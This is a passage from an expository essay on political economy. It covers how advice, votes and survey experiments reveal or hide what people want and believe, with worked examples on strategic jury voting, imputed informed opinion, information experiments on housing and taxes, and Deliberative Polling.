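An observer also can't tell which outcome a legislator wants from the subsidy she chooses after the advice. A legislator who wants an outcome of 0 chooses 0.65 after hearing "high" from a lobbyist who wants 0.1. A legislator who wants an outcome of 0.1 also chooses 0.65 after hearing "high" from a lobbyist who wants 0.3. His bias relative to her is 0.2, so she expects a need of 0.55 and adds her own 0.1. The observer could tell the two legislators apart by their choices before the advice, which were 0.5 and 0.6, but only if the observer knew that both had expected a need of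 0.5.

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* supports the general link between shared aims and informative advice. In its laboratory experiments, senders disclosed less and their messages became less informative as their preferences diverged from the receivers'. Receivers' actions also matched the true state less often, although comparisons between neighbouring levels of disagreement only weakly confirmed this. The most informative equilibrium did not fully explain the data. An observer who used the table to correct for trust would therefore get the direction of the correction right more reliably than its size.

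### When the bias is unknown

So far the legislator has known exactly what the lobbyist wants. In practice she may not know who is paying him, which is one reason governments make lobbyists name their clients. Yet knowing his bias can leave her worse off.

Suppose the lobbyist is equally likely to want a subsidy 0.1 larger or 0.1 smaller than the legislator does, and she can't tell which. In one equilibrium, she chooses 0.26 after "low" and 0.74 after "high". The midpoint of these subsidies is 0.5, so a lobbyist who wants more says "high" when the need is above 0.4, and one who wants less says it when the need is above 0.6. The average need after each word, taken over both kinds of lobbyist, equals the subsidy she chooses. Her expected loss is 0.026, compared with 0.031 when she knows which way he leans. A lobbyist known to favour large subsidies can say "high" credibly only if the word covers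 most of the range, which makes it less informative. When she doesn't know which way he leans, the two words can divide the range more evenly.

A legislator who is wrong about the bias poses a greater problem for the observer. Suppose she thinks the lobbyist wants exactly what she wants, so she sets the subsidy at whatever number he reports. He reports the true need plus 0.1, capped at 1, the top of the range. Her average loss is just under 0.01, which is lower than when she was rightly cautious. If his bias were 0.4, however, believing him would give her an average loss of 0.117, compared with 0.083 if she ignored him.

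Her record now looks like that of someone who wants an outcome of 0.1, because she nearly always gets that outcome. An observer who later learns the true need in each case and assumes she knew it too will attribute the lobbyist's preference to her. More votes won't correct the mistake while the same adviser, whether a lobbyist or an AI system, keeps supplying the numbers. A decision she made without that adviser might reveal the mistake, if the observer knew her beliefs at the time.

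## Does a vote show what the voter wants and believes?

When a lobbyist advises a legislator, one person has the information and another makes the decision. On a committee or a jury, or in an election, each person has a little of the information and they all decide together. Their votes seem easiest to interpret when they know they share a goal, because then nobody has a reason to mislead anybody else. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that even then, it is not always rational for each person to vote for the option that looks better to her.

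Their paper challenged *Condorcet's jury theorem*, a 1785 result by the French mathematician Condorcet. It concerns a vote between two options, one of which is better for everybody. Suppose each voter independently has the same chance of picking the better one, and that chance is above one half. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three and 98% in a group of 101. The theorem depends on voters making their mistakes independently. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that the majority's advantage can shrink or even reverse when voters share sources or follow opinion leaders.

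The theorem also assumes that people vote as their evidence suggests. Austen-Smith and Banks asked whether people who want the better option would do so.

### Three ways to vote

A voter's private signal is her own imperfect evidence about which option is better. She votes *informatively* if she always follows that signal. She votes *sincerely* if she picks the option that looks better based on her own information. *Information aggregation with continuum of types* (Bozbay and Peters, 2017) describes a sincere voter as acting as if her vote alone determined the decision.

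Sincere voting and informative voting can differ. If a voter starts out 80% sure that B is better, she may still think so after receiving a weak signal in favour of A. She then votes for B sincerely but not informatively.

A voter votes *rationally* if her vote gives the best expected result, given how the others vote. Her vote changes the result only when it is pivotal, meaning that the other votes leave the decision open. She should therefore vote for the option that would be better if her vote were pivotal. She may learn something by supposing that it is, because the others' votes depend on their evidence.

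### Voting against one's own evidence

In a simple example, three councillors choose by majority vote between two housing schemes, A and B. They all want whichever scheme would house more families, and at first they think A and B are equally likely to be the better one. Each councillor gets a separate consultant's report, which she can't show to the others. The consultants tend to favour A. Each report recommends A with probability 0.9 if A is better and 0.4 if B is better. Here "a" means a report that recommends A, and "b" means a report that recommends B.

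One councillor reads an "a". Because the schemes started out equally likely, her probability that A is better is:

P(A | a) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69

If she were deciding alone, she would choose A. After a "b", the probability would be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14, and she would choose B. Sincere and informative voting are therefore the same here.

Now suppose the other two vote informatively. Her vote matters only if they split, one for each scheme. The probability of a split depends on which scheme is better:

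P(split | A) = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

P(split | B) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

A split is much more likely if B is better. Combining it with her own "a" gives:

P(A | a, split) = (0.9 × 0.18) / (0.9 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.48) = 0.162 / 0.354 = 0.46

So B is more likely to be the better scheme in the only case where her vote matters. Because she wants the better scheme, she should vote for B, even though her report recommended A and she believes A is probably better.

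If the others split, one of them read an "a" and the other a "b". With her own "a", that makes two reports for A and one for B. But an "a" is only 2.25 times as likely if A is better (0.9 against 0.4), while a "b" is six times as likely if B is better (0.6 against 0.1). One "b" therefore outweighs two "a"s (2.25 × 2.25 ≈ 5.1). If the councillors could share their reports, all three would agree on B.

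The same reasoning applies to her colleagues, but if everyone always voted for B, the reports would be useless. In one equilibrium, one councillor always votes for B while the other two follow their reports. In another, each councillor always votes for B after a "b" and votes for B at random about 2% of the time after an "a". *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) observes that the known equilibria under majority rule usually need either randomness or different behaviour from similar voters, and are hard to compute.

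| How the councillors vote | Votes A needs | Right if A is better | Right if B is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All follow their reports | 2 | 97.2% | 64.8% | 81.0% |
| All follow the randomised strategy | 2 | 96.0% | 66.1% | 81.1% |
| One always votes for B, two follow their reports | 2 | 81.0% | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| All follow their reports | 3 | 72.9% | 93.6% | 83.3% |

One councillor deciding alone would be right 75% of the time, so all four arrangements do better. Condorcet's conclusion holds in this example even though his assumption about behaviour fails.

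### When the three coincide

The last row of the table suggests a remedy, which is to require all three votes for A. A councillor's vote is then pivotal only when both colleagues vote for A. If her own report is "a", she has three "a"s, and A is very likely to be better. If it is "b", she has two "a"s and a "b", and B is better. In both cases she does best to follow her report.

Austen-Smith and Banks found that this holds generally when voters are equally good at judging the options. As Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, restate the result, informative voting is rational if and only if the voting rule is the best one for people who vote informatively. In the councillors' case, let O be the initial odds that A is better. After k reports of "a" among n councillors, the odds are:

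O × 2.25ᵏ / 6ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The rule should require the smallest k for which this value is at least 1. With three councillors and even initial odds, the value is 0.84 for two "a"s and 11.4 for three, so A should need all three votes.

Sincere voting coincides with the other two only if each voter's signal is also strong enough to outweigh her initial belief, whichever way the signal points. If the councillors had started out thinking A had a 60% chance of being better, all three ways of voting would have coincided under simple majority rule. An observer would therefore need to know their initial beliefs quite precisely to infer their reports from their votes.

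The problem disappears if the two options are completely symmetric. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that informative voting is always rational if both options are equally likely to be correct at the outset, voters are equally likely to recognise either one when it is correct, mistakes in either direction are equally bad, and the voting rule treats both options the same.

Even under a good voting rule, people may have reason to vote against their beliefs when some voters are better judges than others. In one example, a committee has two members, one who is always right and one who is nearly always right. If they disagree, the committee chooses the option that was slightly more likely to be right at the start. The weaker member does best to vote for the less likely option every time, because the expert's vote then decides the result. Someone who took his votes at face value would think he strongly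 favored that option, when he is deferring to his colleague.

Real evidence also varies in strength. A councillor might read a report that recommends B strongly or one that barely does, and her vote for B would look the same. When signals can only be "a" or "b", there is always a voting rule that uses them efficiently, but Bozbay and Peters show that there may be no such rule when evidence varies in strength.

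### Large elections and unanimous juries

A tie can reveal much more in a larger group. With the councillors' reports, each additional pair of opposing votes multiplies the odds that A is better by 2.25/6, or 0.375. If a group of 11 vote informatively, a voter who has an "a" and supposes that the other ten split evenly should put the probability that A is better at under 2%.

Even a small difference in signal accuracy matters if the group is big enough. Suppose signals are right 61% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is. If everyone else votes according to their signal, a voter whose signal is "a" should vote for B in any group of 99 or more. Acharya and Meirowitz (2014), in *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, say that sincere voting in this model is an equilibrium of large elections only in "knife edge" cases, where signals are equally accurate whichever option is better.

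Large electorates can still choose well. *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan 1998) shows that where sincere voting would produce Condorcet's result, some equilibrium does too. When all voters have the same goal, the combination of voting strategies that serves it best is an equilibrium. If one voter could gain by changing her strategy, everyone would gain, so the combination would not have been the best.

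Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reached a similar conclusion in 1997 for voters whose preferences differ somewhat. Bhattacharya (2007), in *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections*, explains that only a small fraction of voters in their model vote on their signals. In a large election, that is still enough voters to make the result almost surely the one that fully informed voters would have chosen. The vote total can therefore be a good guide to what the electorate would want with full information, even though most individual votes reveal little about the voters' evidence.

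Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 work on juries is less reassuring. Under a unanimity rule, a vote to convict is pivotal only if every other juror votes to convict. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) explains that the information in this event may outweigh a juror's own signal, which is why unanimity can perform poorly.

Suppose six jurors each have evidence that is right 70% of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start. A juror whose evidence points to innocence would, from that evidence alone, put the chance of guilt at 30%. If the other five vote according to their own evidence and all vote to convict, she should raise this to 97%. She should then vote to convict, even if she would do so only when the chance of guilt is above 90%.

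If the jurors consider the two kinds of mistake equally bad, then in the symmetric equilibrium under the unanimity rule, those with evidence of innocence vote to convict 65% of the time. The jury convicts 19% of innocent defendants and 52% of guilty ones. If four votes out of six were enough to convict, the jurors would have no reason to vote against their evidence, and the jury would convict 7% of the innocent and 74% of the guilty. Adding jurors while still requiring unanimity raises the share of innocent defendants convicted towards 23%.

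A unanimous verdict under this rule is also much weaker evidence than it looks. When the six jurors wrongly convict someone, on average 60% of them had evidence that the person was innocent.

### When the same news divides the voters

The councillors and jurors share a goal, but Bhattacharya studied elections in which the same news makes one group more favourable to a measure and another less so, as with the voter and the landlord in the rent-cap example. He imagines an isolated country voting on free trade. Trade will help whichever sector, industry or agriculture, has a comparative advantage and shrink the other, but nobody knows which sector that is. Industrial workers and farmers each want free trade if their own sector has the advantage.

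Suppose 60% of voters are industrial workers and 40% are farmers, and each voter's evidence is right 70% of the time. If everyone votes informatively for her own sector's interest, free trade gets 54% when industry has the advantage and 46% when agriculture does. A large electorate would then choose what the majority would want with full information. But the total moves by only 8 points, while support within each group moves by 40. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that voters hardly respond to evidence.

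Other equilibria are worse. In one, all the workers vote for free trade and nearly all the farmers vote against it, whatever their evidence. Free trade wins about 60% of the vote even if agriculture has the advantage, in which case most voters would be better off without it. A few farmers with evidence for agriculture vote for free trade, just enough to make a tie somewhat more likely when industry has the advantage. A worker with evidence for agriculture then has no reason to change her vote, because a tie would be evidence for industry that cancels out her own. The workers seem to support free trade on principle, though each would oppose it if she knew agriculture had the advantage.

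Bhattacharya shows that such failures can occur with opposed groups of any size and signals of any precision. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (2024) studies voters who can coordinate and gives conditions under which an equilibrium still uses their information well. In that setting, weak signals and groups of nearly equal size do make success harder.

Voters who share a goal can still get a bad result if their signals are too crude. *On the Possibility of Information Aggregation in Large Elections* (Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga, 2017) gives an example in which all voters want a candidate only if she is moderate, but their signals indicate only whether she leans left or right. Since the signals don't distinguish moderates from extremists, voters can't reliably elect a moderate, however they vote on them. The winner may then differ from the candidate everyone would prefer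 with full information, even though nobody's values have changed and nobody has made a mistake.

### Do people really vote like this?

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory. They put people in groups of three or six and gave each person private information about which of two states, representing guilt and innocence, was true. Each group then voted between two decisions, representing conviction and acquittal. The experimenters varied whether a group needed a majority or unanimity to "convict" and whether it could deliberate before voting.

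Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of people voted to convict when their own information indicated innocence. The researchers judged this roughly consistent with Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions. When the evidence is right 70% of the time, the theory predicts that 31% of those with evidence of innocence vote to convict in a group of three, and 65% in a group of six.

The experiment is good evidence that some people vote against their information when the rule gives them a reason to, but weaker evidence that they do the pivotal-vote calculation. Someone might cast the same vote to convict under unanimity because she thinks one doubtful person should not block the others.

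Strategic voting might be too difficult outside a laboratory, where nobody knows exactly how reliable the evidence is. To test this, Li and Suzuki ran a jury experiment without giving people explicit probabilities for the signals (*Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, 2015). They compared votes under majority and unanimity rules and concluded that people could still vote strategically.

These experiments are better evidence about juries and committees than about national elections. Acharya and Meirowitz report that few empirical scholars of elections believe voters go against their private information in large electorates, though many find it plausible in small groups. Downs's argument about rational ignorance supports the sceptics, since a voter with too little reason to read the manifestos also has too little reason to make calculations about ties. Some scholars propose instead that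 people vote to express themselves. Such a vote might reflect the voter's beliefs about the options, but it might also reflect her loyalty to a party or her wish to be on the right side.

Acharya and Meirowitz offer a different reply, which keeps the voter rational and interested only in the result. Their voter is unsure how many others care about the question. She may attribute a tie to many people voting more or less at random rather than to finely balanced evidence. The tie then need not outweigh her own signal, so sincere voting can be rational in a large electorate. They find that this is possible in most of the environments they consider, meaning that a very small change to any of the others would make it possible there too. But their proof relies on some chance that more than half the electorate is indifferent, and on the indifferent voters choosing at random in just the right proportions.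 Their argument is therefore more convincing as evidence that Austen-Smith and Banks's result is fragile in large elections than as an explanation of why real voters are sincere.

### Reading a vote

The councillor described earlier always votes for B, while her colleagues follow their reports. In a hundred decisions like this one, each colleague votes for A about 65 times and she never does. An observer who assumed that everyone voted sincerely would wrongly conclude that she wanted B whether or not it was better, or that she was almost certain that B was better before reading anything.

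Changing the rule would help expose the mistake. If A needed all three votes and the others still followed their reports, she would do best to follow hers too, and would start voting for A about 65% of the time. Asking her privately which scheme her report made more likely would also help, since she has no reason to lie to someone who plays no part in the decision.

Her vote depends on her expectations about her colleagues as much as on the rule. If she believed that they tossed coins instead of reading their reports, she would learn nothing about the schemes from a split between them. Her probability for A after an "a" would stay at 0.69, and she would vote for A. Two councillors with the same goal, the same initial beliefs and the same report can therefore vote differently because they expect different things of their colleagues.

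An observer who isn't sure how a councillor decides her vote can consider several possibilities. Suppose the observer sees a single vote for B and knows how reliable the reports are. If the councillor follows her report, the vote raises the probability that B is better from 0.5 to 0.86. If she always votes for B, the probability stays at 0.5. An observer who considers these two equally likely should put the probability at 0.59, so most of the rise to 0.86 depended on the assumption that she was voting sincerely.

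## How far do people's policy opinions move when they are given facts?

Votes are hard to interpret partly because they don't show what voters believe. Survey researchers can ask people what they believe. They can also give a fact to some people and not to others, then compare the two groups' opinions of a policy. If people's preferences about outcomes are fixed, a fact should change their policy preferences only by changing a belief that those preferences depend on.

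Public opinion about policies usually moves slowly. Page and Shapiro (1988) collected American survey questions from 1935 to the late 1980s in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*. Of the 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked at least twice, 58% showed no change of 6 percentage points or more. Of the 556 significant changes, 44% were smaller than 10 points. They thought that nearly all of these changes followed events, social trends or news, and that most made sense as responses to new costs and benefits. In a recession, for example, fewer Americans want to spend money on the space programme.

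This fits the idea of fixed outcome preferences but is weak evidence for it. A national total can stay the same while individuals change their opinions in opposite directions, as the voter and the landlord did over the rent cap. Page and Shapiro also judged whether a change was sensible by asking how a citizen with "typical American values" would respond, which takes the values as given. In one of their examples, Americans grew more willing to legalise abortion as more women worked outside the home, but this could just as well be a change in values.

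### Imputing an informed opinion

One way to estimate the effect of knowledge is to compare people who have it with similar people who don't. Larry Bartels did this for votes in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), using surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. Interviewers had rated how well informed each respondent seemed, on a five-point scale. If I is that rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and x is the respondent's social background, the model is in essence:

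P(vote) = Φ[I · f₁(x) + (1 − I) · f₀(x)]

The function f₁ gives a score for a fully informed person with background x, f₀ gives the score for a completely uninformed person, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The analyst fits f₁ and f₀ to reported votes, then sets I to 1 for everybody, which treats them all as fully informed. If well-informed retired farmers mostly voted Republican, the model gives an ill-informed retired farmer a high probability of voting Republican with full information, regardless of how he actually voted.

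Bartels found that people's actual vote probabilities differed by about ten percentage points, on average, from those imputed to them as fully informed voters. In *How smart is the American voter?*, he described actual choices as about halfway between fully informed ones and a coin flip. For example, a voter who would choose the Republican with probability 0.7 if fully informed would actually do so with probability 0.6. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better.

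The same method gives similar results for opinions on policy. In surveys from 1988 and 1992, the public's opinions seemed more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than those imputed to a fully informed public. The errors don't all cancel out, partly because some social groups know more about politics than others.

The weakness of the method is that well-informed people may differ from ill-informed people of the same background in ways other than knowledge. Suppose that half the people of a certain background are environmentalists. Of the environmentalists, 90% support a fuel tax, compared with 30% of the others, and no fact about the tax would change anyone's mind. Environmentalists follow politics more closely, so they make up 80% of the well-informed half of the group and 20% of the ill-informed half. Support for the tax is then 78% among the well informed and 42%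 among the ill informed. Someone using the method would predict that information would raise support among the ill informed by 36 points, although by assumption it would have no effect.

The 36 points can be attributed to knowledge only if we assume that people with the same measured background would want the same things on average, whatever they know. Because the method relies on this assumption, it can't test whether outcome preferences are fixed. If interest in politics comes from a person's values, the "informed" opinion the method assigns her may be that of someone with different values.

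Later work suggests this problem is serious. Matthew Levendusky concluded that the effects of general political information are "much smaller than previous estimates suggest", according to the blog What People Know (2011). In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon used repeated surveys of the same people. He matched Americans who were alike at the start of a campaign, and compared those whose level of information then changed with those whose level didn't. The two groups' voting intentions differed in September, but their votes on election day did not. In Mexico's 2000 election, the differences lasted until election day.

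Sekhon's explanation is that an American campaign gives inattentive voters enough cues to vote like attentive ones. That does not mean they vote as they would with perfect information, and he says that both groups may share the same mistakes. Matching also balances only the traits that the survey measured, but it comes closer than a single survey to showing how a particular voter would have voted if she had learned more. Sekhon doubts that such data can show who would have won if everybody had been well informed, because parties and the news media would have behaved differently too.

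These estimates can also miss effects of knowledge because they use general measures, such as an interviewer's rating of how informed a respondent is. In 2001 the political scientist Martin Gilens argued that knowing facts about a particular policy affects people's opinions in ways that general political knowledge does not capture. Someone can know which party controls the Senate, for example, without knowing whether crime is rising.

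Kim (2017), in *Assessing Civic Competence Against The Normative Benchmark Of Considered Opinions*, measured people's awareness of arguments for and against a policy separately from their factual knowledge, and found that the two affected policy opinions differently. A partisan may score well on a political quiz but know only her own side's case, like the voter in Downs's theory who has seen only the good effects of a government's record. An analyst who uses the quiz score to measure how informed people are would treat her opinion as the one everybody else should be expected to reach.

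### When a fact changes the policy view

An experiment avoids the problem of the environmentalists because chance decides who gets the fact. In Gilens's experiment, respondents who heard that crime in America had been falling were less inclined than others to spend more on prisons, and those who heard that foreign aid took up only a very small part of the federal budget were less inclined to cut it. The effect was largest among people with the most general political knowledge, perhaps because they could more easily work out what the fact meant for the policy.

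A fact about foreign aid can reverse a policy view, just as the study of rent caps did. Suppose someone wants 5% of the budget to go to foreign aid and believes that 20% does. She tells a pollster she wants aid cut. When she learns that the true figure is below 1%, she should want an increase, although she still prefers 5%.

*How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) found that support for the estate tax, an American tax on what people leave when they die, doubled when respondents were told how few people leave enough to owe it. The researchers attribute this to respondents having been extremely misinformed. Someone who thought the tax fell on ordinary families and learns that it falls on a few rich ones learns something about nearly everything she might care about in the tax: who pays, whether her own children will, and whether it reduces inequality.

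Housing policy is a more recent case, in which researchers have looked at what people want separately from what they believe. Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija (2024) report in *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* that people say they want lower housing prices, but that majorities wrongly predict which way prices would go if a region's housing supply changed. In *The Folk Economics of Housing* (2025), the same researchers found that only a minority of urban and suburban residents thought a large increase in a region's housing would lower prices or rents. Large majorities in both parties supported price controls and believed these would do more for affordability than allowing more building.

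Many people who support price controls may want the same outcome as an economist who opposes the controls, and disagree with her only about which policies would achieve it. An observer who saw only their support for price controls might conclude instead that they like regulation or dislike developers, and they do tend to blame developers and landlords for high prices.

*Do Housing Supply Skeptics Learn?* tested whether teaching people about housing supply changes their policy views, using an experiment with four kinds of message. According to California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more building, every message in favour of supply made respondents less sceptical that new homes lower prices. The abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How to persuade to YIMBY?* (2024), gives effects of 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations on economic understanding and on support for looser building rules.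 If half the public supported looser rules and opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations would raise support to 56%, and 0.3 would raise it to 62%.

The messages raised support for new building as much among homeowners as among renters. According to the *homevoter hypothesis*, homeowners oppose new building to protect the value of their homes. A homeowner who wants high prices should become more opposed to building after learning that it lowers them. Homeowners on average became more supportive, so either most of them care more about affordability than about the price of their own home, or the messages influenced them in some other way. The direction in which a belief moves someone's view of a policy can therefore be evidence of the outcome they want.

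The most effective message was an advocacy video that compared the housing market to a cruel game of musical chairs. Its effects were two to three times as large as those of typical economic information or political messages. The video may teach viewers how a shortage works, but it may also make them care more about the people who lose out, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

The messages had no significant effect on whether people wrote to their lawmakers, though an analysis the researchers had not planned suggests that the video led to more letters asking for market-rate housing. The lack of a significant effect is consistent with Downs's argument, since writing a letter takes more time than telling a survey that one supports building. Elmendorf and colleagues found that people's beliefs about housing supply are weak and unstable, so a change measured straight after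 a video may not last until the next election.

### When beliefs move and policy views hardly do

Kuziemko and colleagues found that opinions on other policies moved much less. They randomly chose which of about 4,000 people would receive information, including interactive material on American income inequality, tailored to the respondent, and on the link between top tax rates and economic growth. The information changed people's views about inequality a lot but barely changed which taxes and transfers they supported.

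Distrust of government is part of the explanation. Suppose two voters with the same values think a transfer programme would cost 6 units and do 10 units of good if the government ran it well, and none otherwise. One gives the government a 0.5 chance of running it well and the other a 0.2 chance, so they expect benefits of 5 and 2, and both oppose the programme. Then both learn that inequality is worse than they thought, and they raise their estimate of the good a well-run programme would do to 15. The expected benefits become 7.5 and 3, so only the more trusting voter changes sides.

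In follow-up treatments with another 6,000 people, the researchers prompted some respondents to think badly of the government, and their support for transfer programmes fell substantially. That is good evidence that trust matters, although the prompt may have brought to mind a doubt people already had rather than changed a belief, as when the person in Dietrich and List's example thinks only about how sweet the cakes are. The researchers also found that people did not connect their concern about a social problem with the policies meant to address it. Someone may worry about inequality without having a view on whether a higher minimum wage would reduce it.

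In other cases, the belief that researchers correct may not matter to the policy view. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin ran seven experiments over eleven years on Americans' estimates of how many immigrants live in the country. People guessed too high, and giving them the correct figure lowered their estimates but did little to change their attitudes towards immigration. A respondent who opposes immigration because she expects it to lower wages would need evidence about wages to change her mind, so learning that there are fewer immigrants than she thought gives her no reason to do so.

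An experiment by Alexis Grigorieff, Christopher Roth and Diego Ubfal supports this reading. They gave Americans five statistics about immigrants' characteristics as well as their number, and attitudes towards legal immigrants improved. Correcting only people's beliefs about the number of immigrants was probably a poor test of whether facts matter, because few people's opinions depended on it.

Other policy views, like the objection that the state should not set prices, don't depend on the outcomes the experiment is about. Someone who objects to inheritance taxes on principle would look the same in the results as the voter who distrusts the government. A researcher could tell them apart by asking each whether she would support the policy if she were sure it would work, since the distrustful voter should say yes.

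A refusal to learn is a less likely explanation for these results, because people's beliefs did change. Kim also ran three experiments, including one on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, and one on the state of the economy. People revised their beliefs and attitudes in response to arguments, including those that went against their existing opinions, and took account of how certain the evidence was.

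### What an experiment of this kind estimates

A researcher usually wants to know more than whether a message worked. She wants to know how much a given change in belief changes a choice. Vilfort and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher asks people what they believe, gives a randomly chosen group some information, asks about their beliefs again, and records what they then choose or say they support. In the simplest case she divides one difference by another:

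effect per point of belief = (change in support) / (change in belief)

Each change is the average for the group that got the information minus the average for the group that didn't. A computer usually does the division as two linear regressions, which is why the method is called *two-stage least squares*, or TSLS.

Dividing the average change in support by the average change in belief gives an average effect that puts more weight on people whose beliefs moved further. Suppose half the respondents become 30 points more confident that building lowers rents, and their support for building rises by 3 points, or 0.1 for each point of belief. The other half become 10 points more confident, and their support rises by 5 points, or 0.5 for each point of belief. The average change in support is 4 points and the average change in belief is 20, so the estimate is 0.2. A plain average of the two effects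 would be 0.3. The estimate is lower because the beliefs of the people with the weaker response moved three times as far.

People who already knew the fact, or who don't believe it, get no weight in the estimated effect. The doubling of support for the estate tax is therefore mainly evidence about people who were badly misinformed, and it gives little idea of how an expert would respond to a new finding about taxes.

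The division can go badly wrong when the same fact raises some people's estimates and lowers others'. Imagine an experiment that tells people how many immigrants live in their country, with these results:

| Respondents | Share | Change in estimate | Change in support for immigration | Effect per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had guessed too high | 60% | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Had guessed too low | 40% | +10 | −5 | −0.5 |
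| Everyone, by simple division | 100% | −2 | −2 | +1 |

Believing in a larger immigrant population makes nobody in the experiment support immigration more, though the last row seems to show that it does. People who had guessed too high get a positive weight because they moved in the same direction as the average, and those who had guessed too low get a negative one. A researcher who accounts for the direction in which each person had to revise gets −0.2, a sensible average of 0 and −0.5.

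The problem also occurs in real data. When Vilfort and Zhang re-analysed an experiment on beliefs about the economy, using methods that rule out this kind of error, the estimated effects on three outcomes shrank to between one-third and two-thirds of their former size. Researchers can also avoid the error by giving everyone information but varying what it says. In one experiment that Vilfort and Zhang describe, some households saw a pessimistic forecaster's estimate of the chance of a recession and others saw an optimist's. Anyone who moves towards the forecast she sees would think a recession more likely after seeing the pessimist's forecast than after seeing the optimist's.

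Every version relies on the assumption that information affects the choice only by changing beliefs. Vilfort and Zhang warn that an emotional response can violate this assumption. A change in values would violate it too, because the message would then change a person's choice even if her beliefs stayed the same. An experimenter who reports the effect of a belief on a policy view is therefore assuming that the message did not change preferences over outcomes. If the housing video made viewers both better informed and more sympathetic to renters, the calculation would attribute the whole change in support to what they had learned.

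The researcher also has to assume that the information changed only the belief she measured. Reading a study of rent caps might convince a voter both that the caps cause shortages and that landlords are struggling. If the researcher measures only the belief about shortages, she will mistake any effect of the belief about landlords for an effect of the belief about shortages.

### Deliberative Polling

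The political scientist James Fishkin devised *Deliberative Polling*, which gives people much more than a fact. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to a meeting. Participants read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small moderated groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. Then they take the survey again.

The results broadly agree with those of imputation. Researchers who applied both methods to the same respondents found that political awareness strongly affected individual opinions. These effects mostly cancelled out across the public, but on a significant minority of issues overall opinion shifted substantially. The agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that facts cause the shifts. Taking an interest in politics may change what people care about, and so could a weekend of political discussion.

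The best-known American case is America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care. A control group answered the same questions without attending. Participants' policy opinions changed a great deal, and Democrats and Republicans mostly moved closer together. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about four in five to about two in five. Most single facts change opinions far less. In 2021 the organisers held a larger online event about climate and energy, and opinions moved on most of its questions too.

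When opponents move closer together, it suggests they wanted some of the same things. Suppose two people share the rent-cap voter's utilities, but one supports the cap because he thinks it has a 0.7 chance of working, and the other opposes it because he thinks the chance is 0.2. If the experts persuade both that the chance is 0.4, both will oppose it. The same evidence would not bring the voter and the landlord together. But the parties would also move closer together if their members came to care about the same things over the weekend, or became reluctant to offend people they had got to know.

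The control group shows that the weekend caused the changes, but not which part of it did, so it doesn't help to choose between these explanations. Participants read the briefing papers, heard experts, met people from the other party, and knew that researchers were watching. Besides learning about policy, they came to feel more warmly towards their political opponents.

Researchers can check whether the participants who learned the most also changed their opinions the most, but this has the same problem as imputation. Careful listeners may learn more facts and also be more affected by a stranger's account of being deported. The participants who learned the most would then have changed their opinions the most even if the facts had made no difference.

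An experiment within a Deliberative Poll in New Haven, Connecticut, came closer to isolating the effect of discussion. Participants considered whether to expand a local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue. Half discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first, so the researchers could compare people who had already discussed a question with people at the same event who had not. Discussion changed opinions about the airport only slightly, and opinions about revenue sharing much more. The airport, unlike revenue sharing, was already a prominent local issue. That fits the idea that discussion works by informing people, since they had less left to learn about the airport. But they may also have had firmer feelings about it.

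To separate the explanations, the organisers would have had to measure outcome preferences, as well as policy opinions and knowledge, before and after the event. Most studies of information and opinion don't do this. Nall and colleagues asked people about an outcome, whether they wanted lower housing prices, but didn't ask both before and after giving them information. The organisers could have asked the Republicans in Texas, on the first and last days, how much it would matter to them if one of two immigration laws split up more immigrant families but both had exactly the same effects on wages, crime and public spending. If their answers stayed the same while their support for forced returns halved, a change in their beliefs would be the better explanation.

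## Can information change what people value, and could we tell?

Measuring what people want before and after they learn something makes sense only if their wants might change. Many economists would advise against assuming that they do. The best-known defence of this advice is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), whose title means "there is no disputing about tastes". People usually take this to mean that argument has to stop once it reaches a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker propose instead to treat tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

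They argue that economists can explain an apparent change of taste as a change in what people know, what things cost them, or how skilled they are, and that such explanations are easier to test than an appeal to new tastes. They conclude that economists should hold tastes constant and keep looking for whatever else has changed.

### Explaining a new taste without one

Stigler and Becker assume that people want goods only for what they can make from them with time and skill. A music lover, for example, produces enjoyment from hours of listening and from her ability to follow what she hears, and that ability grows as she listens.

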